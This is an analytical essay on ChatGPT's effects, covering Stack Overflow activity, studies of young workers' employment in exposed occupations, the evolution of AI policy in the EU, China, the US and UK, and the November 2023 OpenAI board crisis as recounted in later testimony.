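The 25% fall in activity on Stack Overflow in only about six months, relative to comparable forums, is better evidence. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who made that estimate, found larger falls for the most popular programming languages. One would expect this if ChatGPT was the cause, since its training data included more examples of those languages. They also found that the quality of the remaining posts had not changed much and that experienced users had cut back about as much as beginners, so ChatGPT was apparently not just replacing the easy questions. Stack Overflow had been losing activity before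 November 2022 and kept shrinking in the following years. The later decline is harder to attribute to one release, since by then programmers had many assistants to choose from.

The evidence on jobs is much harder to interpret than the evidence on forum posting because companies are slower to change how they hire, whereas people can stop posting at any time without anyone's approval.

### Did young workers' jobs break from trend?

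The best-known study of the question, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with. Software developers and customer service staff are among the most exposed.

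They found no general loss of jobs. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, and almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. In July 2025 the gap was 15%.

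Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The decline is steepest in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and it does not appear where they mostly use it for help doing tasks themselves. Pay has hardly moved. This is roughly what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners' work, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. Brynjolfsson told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that AI is "not the whole story, but it's part of the story".

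In a longer sample of firms, going back to 2018, the most exposed occupations began to decline relative to the least exposed before ChatGPT came out, and on average the decline did not speed up afterward. The most exposed occupations had pulled ahead during the pandemic, by about 13 percentage points at the peak in mid-2020. They had lost all 13 points by November 2022 and another 17 by mid-2026. The decline averaged roughly 0.45 points a month before ChatGPT and 0.4 points a month after it.

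An argument for a break has to show that the decline in AI-exposed jobs was more than a return to normal after a pandemic boom. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) argues that such a decline would have stopped once employment was back to normal, whereas it continued for more than three years. This is reasonable, but it assumes that 2018 and 2019 were normal, and it shows that something was reducing employment after 2022 without showing when that began.

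Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, think the decline in job openings was mostly due to interest rates. They looked at 238 million American job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025 and found that openings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than half a year before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022 and had added more than five percentage points by the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026).

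They also doubt that firms could have reacted so fast. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Companies would have had to decide within months that an unreliable chatbot could do junior staff's work, and then reorganize around it, before ChatGPT Enterprise went on sale that August. Iscenko and Curto Millet overstate this a little when they date OpenAI's programming interface to March 2023, because OpenAI had been selling access to earlier models that way since 2020. Still, the Census figures on adoption make a national wave of AI-driven hiring cuts in early 2023 very hard to believe.

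A general hiring freeze can look like a cut in junior hiring alone, because it shrinks only the youngest age group. Suppose an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody is hired or dismissed for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the 22-to-25 group, and no new 22-year-olds replace them, so the group loses a quarter of its members. The older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. In the job advertisements, openings for junior and senior staff fell roughly in parallel.

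This explanation fits 2023 much better than 2026. Someone who was 22 when ChatGPT came out was 25 or 26 by June 2026, so nearly everyone in the original group had aged out of it. The shortfall in 2026 must therefore come from weak hiring since ChatGPT's release. Interest rates stopped rising in 2023 and later fell, so the 2022 freeze cannot be the only thing that has kept firms from hiring young people into exposed jobs.

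Both camps cite the same earlier research, by Gregor Zens and colleagues, on which occupations suffer when interest rates rise. Iscenko and Curto Millet point to its finding that easily automated jobs suffer more. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen obtained the data and found that the jobs most exposed to AI were, on average, less exposed to interest rates, largely because of trades such as construction. Adjusting for exposure to interest rates does not change their results, as the table shows. But the data predate 2020 and mostly capture effects on industries that make goods, so they may not reflect how the 2022 rate rises affected office work.

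| Adjustment | Gap at ages 22–25, most against least exposed occupations (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for the share of graduates in an occupation cuts the gap in half, far more than adjusting for interest rates does. With all three adjustments, the gap is no longer statistically significant. Two explanations are consistent with the payroll data. Something else may have gone wrong for young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

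ADP's customers are also not representative of the country. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 points at ADP's firms but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, and the second figure is within the margin of error of zero. The two sources give similar figures for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. Their figures differ for education, health care and public administration, perhaps partly because the bureau changed how it weights the survey. The shortfall among young office workers looks real, but its size nationally is uncertain.

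*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the Stanford team's February reply to its critics, provided the most useful result on timing. The team compared exposed and less exposed young workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that hit a whole firm at once. In this comparison, the decline became significant only in 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accepted that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. By August, after improvements to the data, the within-firm estimates had become more sensitive to the choice of method, so the 2024 date is tentative, but it fits the slow pace of adoption much better than November 2022 does.

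Other researchers disagree about the timing of the effect and whether it exists. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum followed 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms and found that junior hiring slowed from the first quarter of 2023 at firms that advertised for staff to integrate AI, according to AI World's summary. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, mentions similar findings in the United Kingdom. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found effects on pay and hours that were close to zero. They also saw a decline among young workers but could not attribute it to AI.

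French data show the same pattern in hiring. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France and the business school HEC, compared more than 1,500 occupations. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The gap, which shrinks with age, amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year.

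Yet young people in exposed occupations also left their jobs less often. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported that endings of permanent contracts fell by 23% in these occupations and by 6% in the least exposed ones. When hires and departures fall by similar proportions, the number of people employed may change little. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* summary finds no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. A 28% fall in hires is therefore less serious than a 28% fall in jobs, and it is not directly comparable with the American 19%, which measures something different.

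The French case does not rule out the interest-rate explanation either, because the European Central Bank started raising rates in July 2022. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), the French Treasury (DG Trésor) concluded that research cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

### ChatGPT on the first four tests

Public use of chatbots broke sharply from its previous trend, and so did activity on Stack Overflow relative to comparable sites. Start-up funding also jumped, but there is no comparison group to show how much of the increase ChatGPT caused. The evidence is against a break in young workers' employment in November 2022, because its relative decline was already under way and job openings had peaked that spring. An effect of AI on their employment is plausible, but it probably became noticeable later.

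**Counterfactual dependence.** Chatbots in general depended little on ChatGPT's release. Several labs had the technology and GPT-4 was already trained, so it seems that without the release, chatbots would have been delayed by at most a few months to a year. The release had more effect on when Bard and Claude came out. It had the most effect on OpenAI's position, since the company might never have had the same audience if it had opened its chatbot second.

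A few executives at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic shaped the early consequences by deciding, between December 2022 and March 2023, what to release and when. The larger consequences have depended on what hundreds of millions of users and a great many employers do. For example, programmers chose to ask fewer questions on Stack Overflow, and no board could have prevented that.

**Duration.** The mass audience has lasted and grown, and the leading labs still release chatbots to the public. Stack Overflow has not recovered. The gap in young people's employment was still widening in mid-2026, but how much of it is due to AI, let alone to one product launch, remains an open question.

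## AI policy before and after ChatGPT

Governments had been drafting rules for AI for years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The European Commission had proposed a general law, the AI Act, in April 2021, and China had issued rules on AI-generated content five days before the release. Judging whether ChatGPT changed AI policy therefore requires a list of the policies that already existed.

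### Rules and drafts on 30 November 2022

| Measure | State on 30 November 2022 | Next step already planned |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposed in April 2021; member states had a joint text | Ministers' vote on 6 December; committee vote in Parliament in early 2023 |
| China's deep synthesis rules | Issued on 25 November | In force from 10 January 2023 |
| US risk management framework (NIST) | Second draft, August 2022 | Final version in January 2023 |
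| US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Published in October 2022 | None, as it is not binding |
| US state laws | Nearly 150 bills since 2019, up to 19 enacted | Legislative sessions of 2023 |
| Council of Europe convention | Negotiations since April 2022 | Draft due in November 2023 |

The EU's law was the most ambitious. The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications, and left most others alone. To become law, it needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of member states' ministers. According to the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), dated 25 November, the member states' representatives had unanimously backed a compromise text a week earlier,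 after 19 months of work. That text already had a chapter on general-purpose AI, and its definition of an AI system mentioned "generative AI systems". Ministers adopted it six days after ChatGPT's release.

China's rules cover "deep synthesis", a term for AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Providers must verify their users' identities and label output that might mislead the public. The rules explicitly include services that imitate human conversation, so China had binding rules for chatbots before ChatGPT's public release.

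When ChatGPT was released in November 2022, the United States had no general AI law. Congress had ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and the White House had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a list of five principles. The US government had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. State legislators introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026). The few that passed were mostly narrow. Illinois, for example, had regulated the use of AI to assess job applicants' video interviews since 2020.

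The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, was negotiating the first binding international treaty on AI.

### What went ahead, what changed course and what was new

Several of these measures went ahead much as planned, and their progress did not depend on ChatGPT. China's deep synthesis rules took effect on schedule, and NIST published its framework on 26 January 2023. The Council of Europe adopted its convention in May 2024, about six months late. The EU kept its list of banned practices and its duties for high-risk uses, though it changed many of the details. The Blueprint had no planned next step.

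Other policies were already under way but changed direction, most clearly the EU's treatment of general-purpose AI. The United Kingdom's approach also changed. In July 2022 the British government proposed to leave AI to existing regulators, guided by a few principles and without a new law. By the end of 2023 it had set up a state institute to test the most capable models and hosted a summit on their dangers.

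Three prominent measures began only after ChatGPT's release. China's internet regulator published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Two days later, ministers and company leaders met at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on AI risks. Ulnicane's *Governance fix?* counts the Bletchley summit among the first international initiatives specifically on generative AI, along with reports by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the Hiroshima process, which the G7 governments started in May 2023.

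But even these measures drew on earlier policy. China's generative AI measures require providers whose services can influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The government had set up that registry in 2022 for recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see in their feeds. Biden's order cited both the Blueprint and NIST's framework as groundwork and gave NIST much of the work. The new measures' existence and timing thus depended on ChatGPT, or on the wider boom in generative AI, more than their content did.

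### How the EU came to regulate general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not mention general-purpose AI. It set rules according to what a system is used for, and such rules are hard to apply to a system with no particular use. If one company builds a recruitment tool on another's language model, for example, the law has to determine which of them is responsible for the tool.

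The EU's member states first chose to exempt makers of general-purpose AI systems from the AI Act's requirements. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which Slovenia drafted while chairing the Council's meetings, added an Article 52a a year and a day before ChatGPT's release. Under this article, selling or using a general-purpose system would not by itself trigger any of the Act's requirements, but a company that put such a system to a regulated use would have to meet them.

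France took over the presidency of the Council of the EU in January 2022, and in May the Council's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022) replaced the exemption with Articles 4a to 4c. Providers of general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes would have to manage risks, govern their training data, keep technical documentation and ensure accuracy and cybersecurity. They would also have to give companies building on their systems the information needed to comply. The duties covered open-source systems but exempted small and medium-sized companies.

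The Czech chair softened the French draft in the second half of 2022. Under the November text, the duties would apply only after the Commission had decided how to adapt them to general-purpose AI, which it had to do within 18 months of the law's entry into force. The text also kept a large loophole from the French draft. A provider could escape the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

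Industry and the Council were already arguing about whether to regulate general-purpose AI before most people had heard of such systems. On the day of ChatGPT's release, BusinessEurope (2022), the European employers' federation, published a statement on the Council's text of the AI Act, objecting that broad regulation of these systems contradicted the Act's risk-based logic.

The Parliament had planned its committee vote for the first quarter of 2023 but did not adopt its position until June. By then it had added an Article 28b on "foundation models", the large models underneath products such as ChatGPT. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note from 28 November, the Council wanted to regulate systems that might be put to high-risk uses and let the Commission work out the details, while the Parliament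 wanted to regulate the models and write the requirements into the law. The note offered a compromise with duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for those with "systemic risk", meaning those whose unusual capabilities could seriously harm society as a whole.

The final Act largely follows this compromise. The table compares the Act's main provisions on chatbots, generated content and general-purpose models with the text that member states had ready when ChatGPT came out.

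| Provision of the final Act | In the Council's text of 25 November 2022? |
|---|---|
| Chatbots must tell people they are dealing with AI | Yes, from the 2021 proposal |
| Users must disclose deepfakes | Yes, from the 2021 proposal |
| Model makers must keep technical documentation | Yes, if others might put the system to high-risk use |
| Model makers must inform companies that build on their models | Yes, on the same condition |
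| Makers of the most capable models must secure them against theft and attack | Partly, as a duty for systems with possible high-risk uses |
| Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks | Partly, as risk management for high-risk uses |
| Model makers must have a policy for respecting copyright | No |
| Model makers must publish a summary of their training data | No |
| Generated content must carry a machine-readable mark | No |
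| Stricter rules apply above a threshold of computing power | No |
| Codes of practice spell out the duties of model makers | No |
| A central AI Office supervises model makers | No |

About half of these provisions, depending on how finely one divides the law, have no counterpart in the November 2022 text. The older provisions cover disclosure to users and the flow of information between companies, while the newer ones regulate the model itself, regardless of how it is used.

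The new provisions may also have had sources other than ChatGPT. Artists were already protesting in the autumn of 2022 against image generators trained on their work, and those protests could have led to the copyright rules without any chatbot. US policy may have influenced the computing threshold. The EU's draft of 28 November 2023 set it at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order a month earlier, before the negotiators lowered it to 10^25.

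The boom also created opposition to the rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties for foundation models with codes of conduct that companies would write for themselves. France had introduced the first such duties 18 months earlier, before Mistral, a promising French AI company, was founded in April 2023. The negotiators kept the binding duties but made concessions to open models. *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023), a draft from the last days of the talks, exempted developers who publish their model's parameters from several obligations, whereas the French text of 2022 had treated open-source systems like any others.

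Without ChatGPT, the EU would very probably still have regulated general-purpose AI, but more lightly. The member states' version of the law covered only systems with possible high-risk uses, and many companies might have avoided it with careful legal advice.

The timing of ChatGPT's release mattered more for the EU's AI Act than for chatbots in general, because the member states had settled their position on the law but the Parliament had not. If the first popular chatbot had appeared a year later, the Parliament could have voted on schedule, and it and the member states might have finished the law before most politicians had any reason to think about the risks of large models. A delay of two or three months would have been more realistic, since GPT-4 was already trained and Microsoft was about to put it into Bing. That shorter delay would probably have made no difference, because the negotiations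 ran until December 2023.

### What officials thought before and after

The best before-and-after evidence on policymakers comes from American local government. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues asked elected officials of counties, towns and cities the same questions in the spring of 2022 (524 respondents) and in May and June 2023 (504 respondents).

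| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI: all officials | 56% | 74% |
| The government should regulate AI: Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| The government should regulate AI: Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

If the two waves are treated as independent random samples, the 18-point rise in support for regulation is about six times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Attributing the rise to ChatGPT is harder because there was no comparison group, and a single survey before the release cannot show whether support was already growing. The period also included the releases of Stable Diffusion, GPT-4, Bing's chatbot and Bard. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with large-scale risks, published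 an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. On 30 May, in the middle of the second survey, the heads of the leading AI labs signed a statement that AI posed a risk of human extinction. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other influences.

Local officials also had little to do with the major measures of 2023. Most (57%) thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make them. Their answers are better evidence of the general political mood than of what motivated the AI Act or Biden's order.

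Bill counts are consistent with the survey. Members of Congress introduced 88 AI-related bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, which Hatz and colleagues report as a 440% increase on the year before, implying about 35 in 2022. State legislators introduced nearly 150 bills from 2019 to 2022, an average of about 37 a year, so the number of state bills does not seem to have been climbing before ChatGPT.

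Legislative calendars exaggerate the jump, however. A new Congress began in January 2023. Unfinished bills lapse at the end of each Congress, and members reintroduce many of them in the first months of the next. Several state legislatures, including that of Texas, hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Comparing 2023 with 2021 would therefore be fairer than comparing it with 2022. Even so, these cycles can hardly explain a fivefold increase in state bills. Only 14 of the 191 state bills became law in 2023.

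Some support for regulation predated ChatGPT. In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey, and 129 offices responded. They found broad support in both parties for AI policy, including some of the more controversial kinds of regulation. The response rate was only about 2%, so legislators interested in AI may well be overrepresented. Still, together with case studies of laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, the survey suggests that AI had not yet become a partisan issue.

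The two American studies differ on whether the parties moved closer together on AI after 2022. Among local officials, the gap between Democrats and Republicans fell from 32 points in 2022 to 16 in 2023. Jacobson and colleagues see fewer chances for the parties to cooperate since 2022, as lobbying became more organised and proposals moved from studying AI to restricting it. The studies can both be right if the sudden attention of 2023 brought the parties together for a while and the details of regulation then divided them. In that case, part of the change in attitudes after ChatGPT was temporary.

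In Sweden, politicians were slow to join the debate about AI. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched the opinion pages of leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, company representatives 15 and politicians 14. Three readers classified each article by whether it stressed concrete near-term risks, hypothetical or existential risks, or no risks. Articles stressed near-term risks more from 2022 onwards. But ChatGPT was only available for the last month of 2022, so the shift may have begun before its release, and 74 articles over more than two decades are too few to date a change precisely. The author counts cover the whole period, so they cannot show whether ChatGPT brought more politicians into the debate.

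Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, makes a stronger claim about the United Kingdom. She concludes from an analysis of policy that the government changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis, after the new models had spread fears of an existential threat to humanity. The dates support her emphasis on the perceived crisis over the product. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the government published a white paper that kept the light regulatory approach of 2022. It announced a taskforce on large models in April and the Bletchley summit in June. GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came out between mid-March and the end of May. ChatGPT created the audience for those warnings, but its release alone had not changed the government's plans.

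### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists call an event that suddenly draws attention to a problem a focusing event. The idea is part of John Kingdon's 1984 theory of how issues reach the political agenda. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, applies the theory to American AI policy and describes three largely independent processes. In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem that the government should solve. In the second, specialists refine proposals until they seem technically feasible and politically acceptable. The third is politics itself, including the public mood, pressure from interest groups and changes of government.

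These processes usually do not line up. A policy window is a period when they do, giving a proposal a real chance of adoption. It often closes within months. "Policy entrepreneurs" are people who have already been promoting a solution and use the window to present it as an answer to a problem that has suddenly drawn wide attention.

Suppose a town engineer has wanted a pedestrian crossing outside a school for six years. A car hits a child there, and within a month the council builds the crossing from the engineer's old drawings. The accident led the council to act when it did, and it built a crossing because the drawings were ready. Without them, it might have put up a warning sign, or announced a review and not followed it up.

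ChatGPT was an unusual focusing event because the typical one is a disaster, and ChatGPT's launch caused no obvious harm. It let legislators try the technology for themselves. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) treats it as a focusing event that helped the large technology companies gain power over policy. The companies could gain this power even as governments rushed to regulate, because governments suddenly needed expertise on large models and had to get much of it from the companies that built them.

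ChatGPT may have caused the policies that followed by persuading governments that AI was urgent, or it may mainly have given people who already had proposals an occasion to get them adopted. In the first case, the measures of 2023 should include things that nobody had been drafting before November 2022, while in the second they should resemble earlier drafts.

Each reading fits a different part of the European law. The provisions on documentation and on information for other companies come almost directly from the French text of 2022. The systemic risk rules do not, although some of their supporters had been waiting for a chance to push for regulation. The Future of Life Institute had lobbied the EU to cover general-purpose AI since 2021, long before it organised the pause letter.

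The United States had fewer policy proposals ready. Schiff analysed 63 federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020. He found that they often mentioned ethics but seldom turned it into specific proposals, and that the events and figures they cited were mostly about economic growth and competition with other countries. He finished revising his article in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and concluded that the policy window was "not yet closed". When attention to AI surged in 2023, Congress passed no general AI law, and the President acted by executive order.

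This difference in preparation may explain much about which policies lasted. The EU already had a bill in progress and could add to it. An American president could act quickly without a bill, but the next president could cancel the policy just as quickly. This is only one comparison, and the outcome of the 2024 election also mattered.

### Which measures still stand

Of the three prominent measures that began after ChatGPT, China's has lasted best. Its generative AI measures are titled "interim" but still apply more than three years after they took effect.

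President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was issued. His administration kept the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created to test advanced models, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US government's actions on the most capable models in 2026 were based on new decisions made in response to later models.

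The Bletchley summit led to further summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, none of which had "safety" in its title. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris summit's final declaration. Britain's AI Safety Institute is still testing models, though the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models are the strongest surviving result of the policy changes that followed ChatGPT. The duties have applied since August 2025 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, examine models and order changes. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*).

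The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result.

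The EU has postponed much of what it had planned before ChatGPT. The duties for high-risk uses, the core of the 2021 proposal, were due to apply in August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) describes the amending law that came into force that July and extended the deadlines. The new date for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while the amendment was still being negotiated.

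The same amendment added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists this as the ninth prohibited practice. The other eight bans have applied since February 2025, and the new one took effect on 2 December 2026.

The effect of the rules for general-purpose models will depend on enforcement. A report by the policy group Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, found the AI Office's planned staff and budget too small and recommended having at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and two other organisations warned that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about their own models. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including figures for the computing power used in training.

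## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him five days later. Four directors were enough to remove him, whereas the effects of ChatGPT depended on how hundreds of millions of people used it. Most of the people involved in the crisis have since testified under oath, so the reasons for Altman's dismissal and return are much clearer now.

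### How a nonprofit could dismiss the chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power and capped investors' returns. Microsoft invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board. The nonprofit's directors controlled the whole group and owed their duty to the mission rather than to investors. The bylaws let a majority of them remove any other director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting.

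The board's financial position was much weaker than its legal one. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that, under the terms agreed in 2023, OpenAI would have to pay out $275 billion before every party reached its cap. Microsoft could collect $92 billion of this and the nonprofit $6.08 billion, or about 2%. The nonprofit would also get any profits beyond that point, but investors' caps were due to rise by 20% a year from 2025. Employees also held shares, and in November 2023 they were about to sell some in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

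Three of the nine directors left during 2023 and OpenAI did not replace them. The remaining six were Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors: the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, the policy researcher Helen Toner, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. Four votes now made a majority. In sworn testimony from October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

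### The case against Altman

Sutskever took his concerns to the independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever then compiled a 52-page document whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard of them. Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

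Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that she had given Altman a written list of complaints as early as September 2022. The list described constant panic, shifting priorities and a drive to reach $100 million in revenue by whatever route.

Sutskever did little to check what Murati told him. When OpenAI's lawyer went through the document with him, he said it had not occurred to him to speak to several of the colleagues it named. One charge concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, had to pass an internal safety panel. Sutskever acknowledged he had known about this only second-hand and still did not know whether the panel had reviewed the model. He called the process leading to the dismissal "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

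The directors also had grievances. Toner testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time of the launch, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" and said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

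Toner said within weeks that the board had acted because of a lack of trust, not AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported. Many people had assumed there was a safety scare. At the trial she described a "pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Trust and safety overlap, because directors who cannot rely on the chief executive's reports cannot supervise safety. But the testimony does not point to any dangerous discovery that forced the board to act that week.

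### From 16 to 22 November

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman by video call the next day, minutes before the public announcement. In its statement, the board said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but it gave no examples. The four also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned as president within hours. Three senior researchers then resigned too. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, testified that he had not known about the decision beforehand.

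By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were preparing paperwork for a new company that could hire OpenAI's staff. On Saturday or Sunday, the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president, had left OpenAI to found the company. They joined a call with the board and, as Sutskever remembers it, were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost immediately.

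Altman spent Sunday at OpenAI's offices negotiating his return, with Nadella as mediator. Murati was by then on his side, and their text messages suggest that she had already rehired him. The board refused to reinstate him and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. "Sam this is very bad", Murati texted Altman that night. She told him that the directors had gone through all their reasons with her and were convinced of their decision.

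On Monday 20 November, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft, and he offered to hire anyone who followed them. OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, although he had helped organise Altman's dismissal three days earlier. He later testified that he had feared the company would be destroyed. Field puts the final number of signatures at more than 750, out of about 770 employees.

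The two sides reached an agreement on the night of 21 November. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-head of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat and accepted an outside investigation. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. OpenAI did not publish a written report of the investigation.

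### Where the witnesses disagree

Much of this evidence comes from a 2024 lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and now owns a competitor, xAI. Musk alleged that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the nonprofit's mission in order to enrich themselves. Several witnesses had a stake in the result. Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Sutskever told the court that his OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His criticism of Altman is more credible because it ran against his financial interest.

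Murati's role is the most confusing. She testified that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had sometimes deceived her, but that she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the board for a fuller justification. Toner testified that Murati's concerns had been a significant factor in the decision, and that Murati then seemed uninterested in telling her own team this. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Both accounts may be accurate, since people can complain about a manager for a year without wanting him dismissed, and Murati called her complaints "completely management related".

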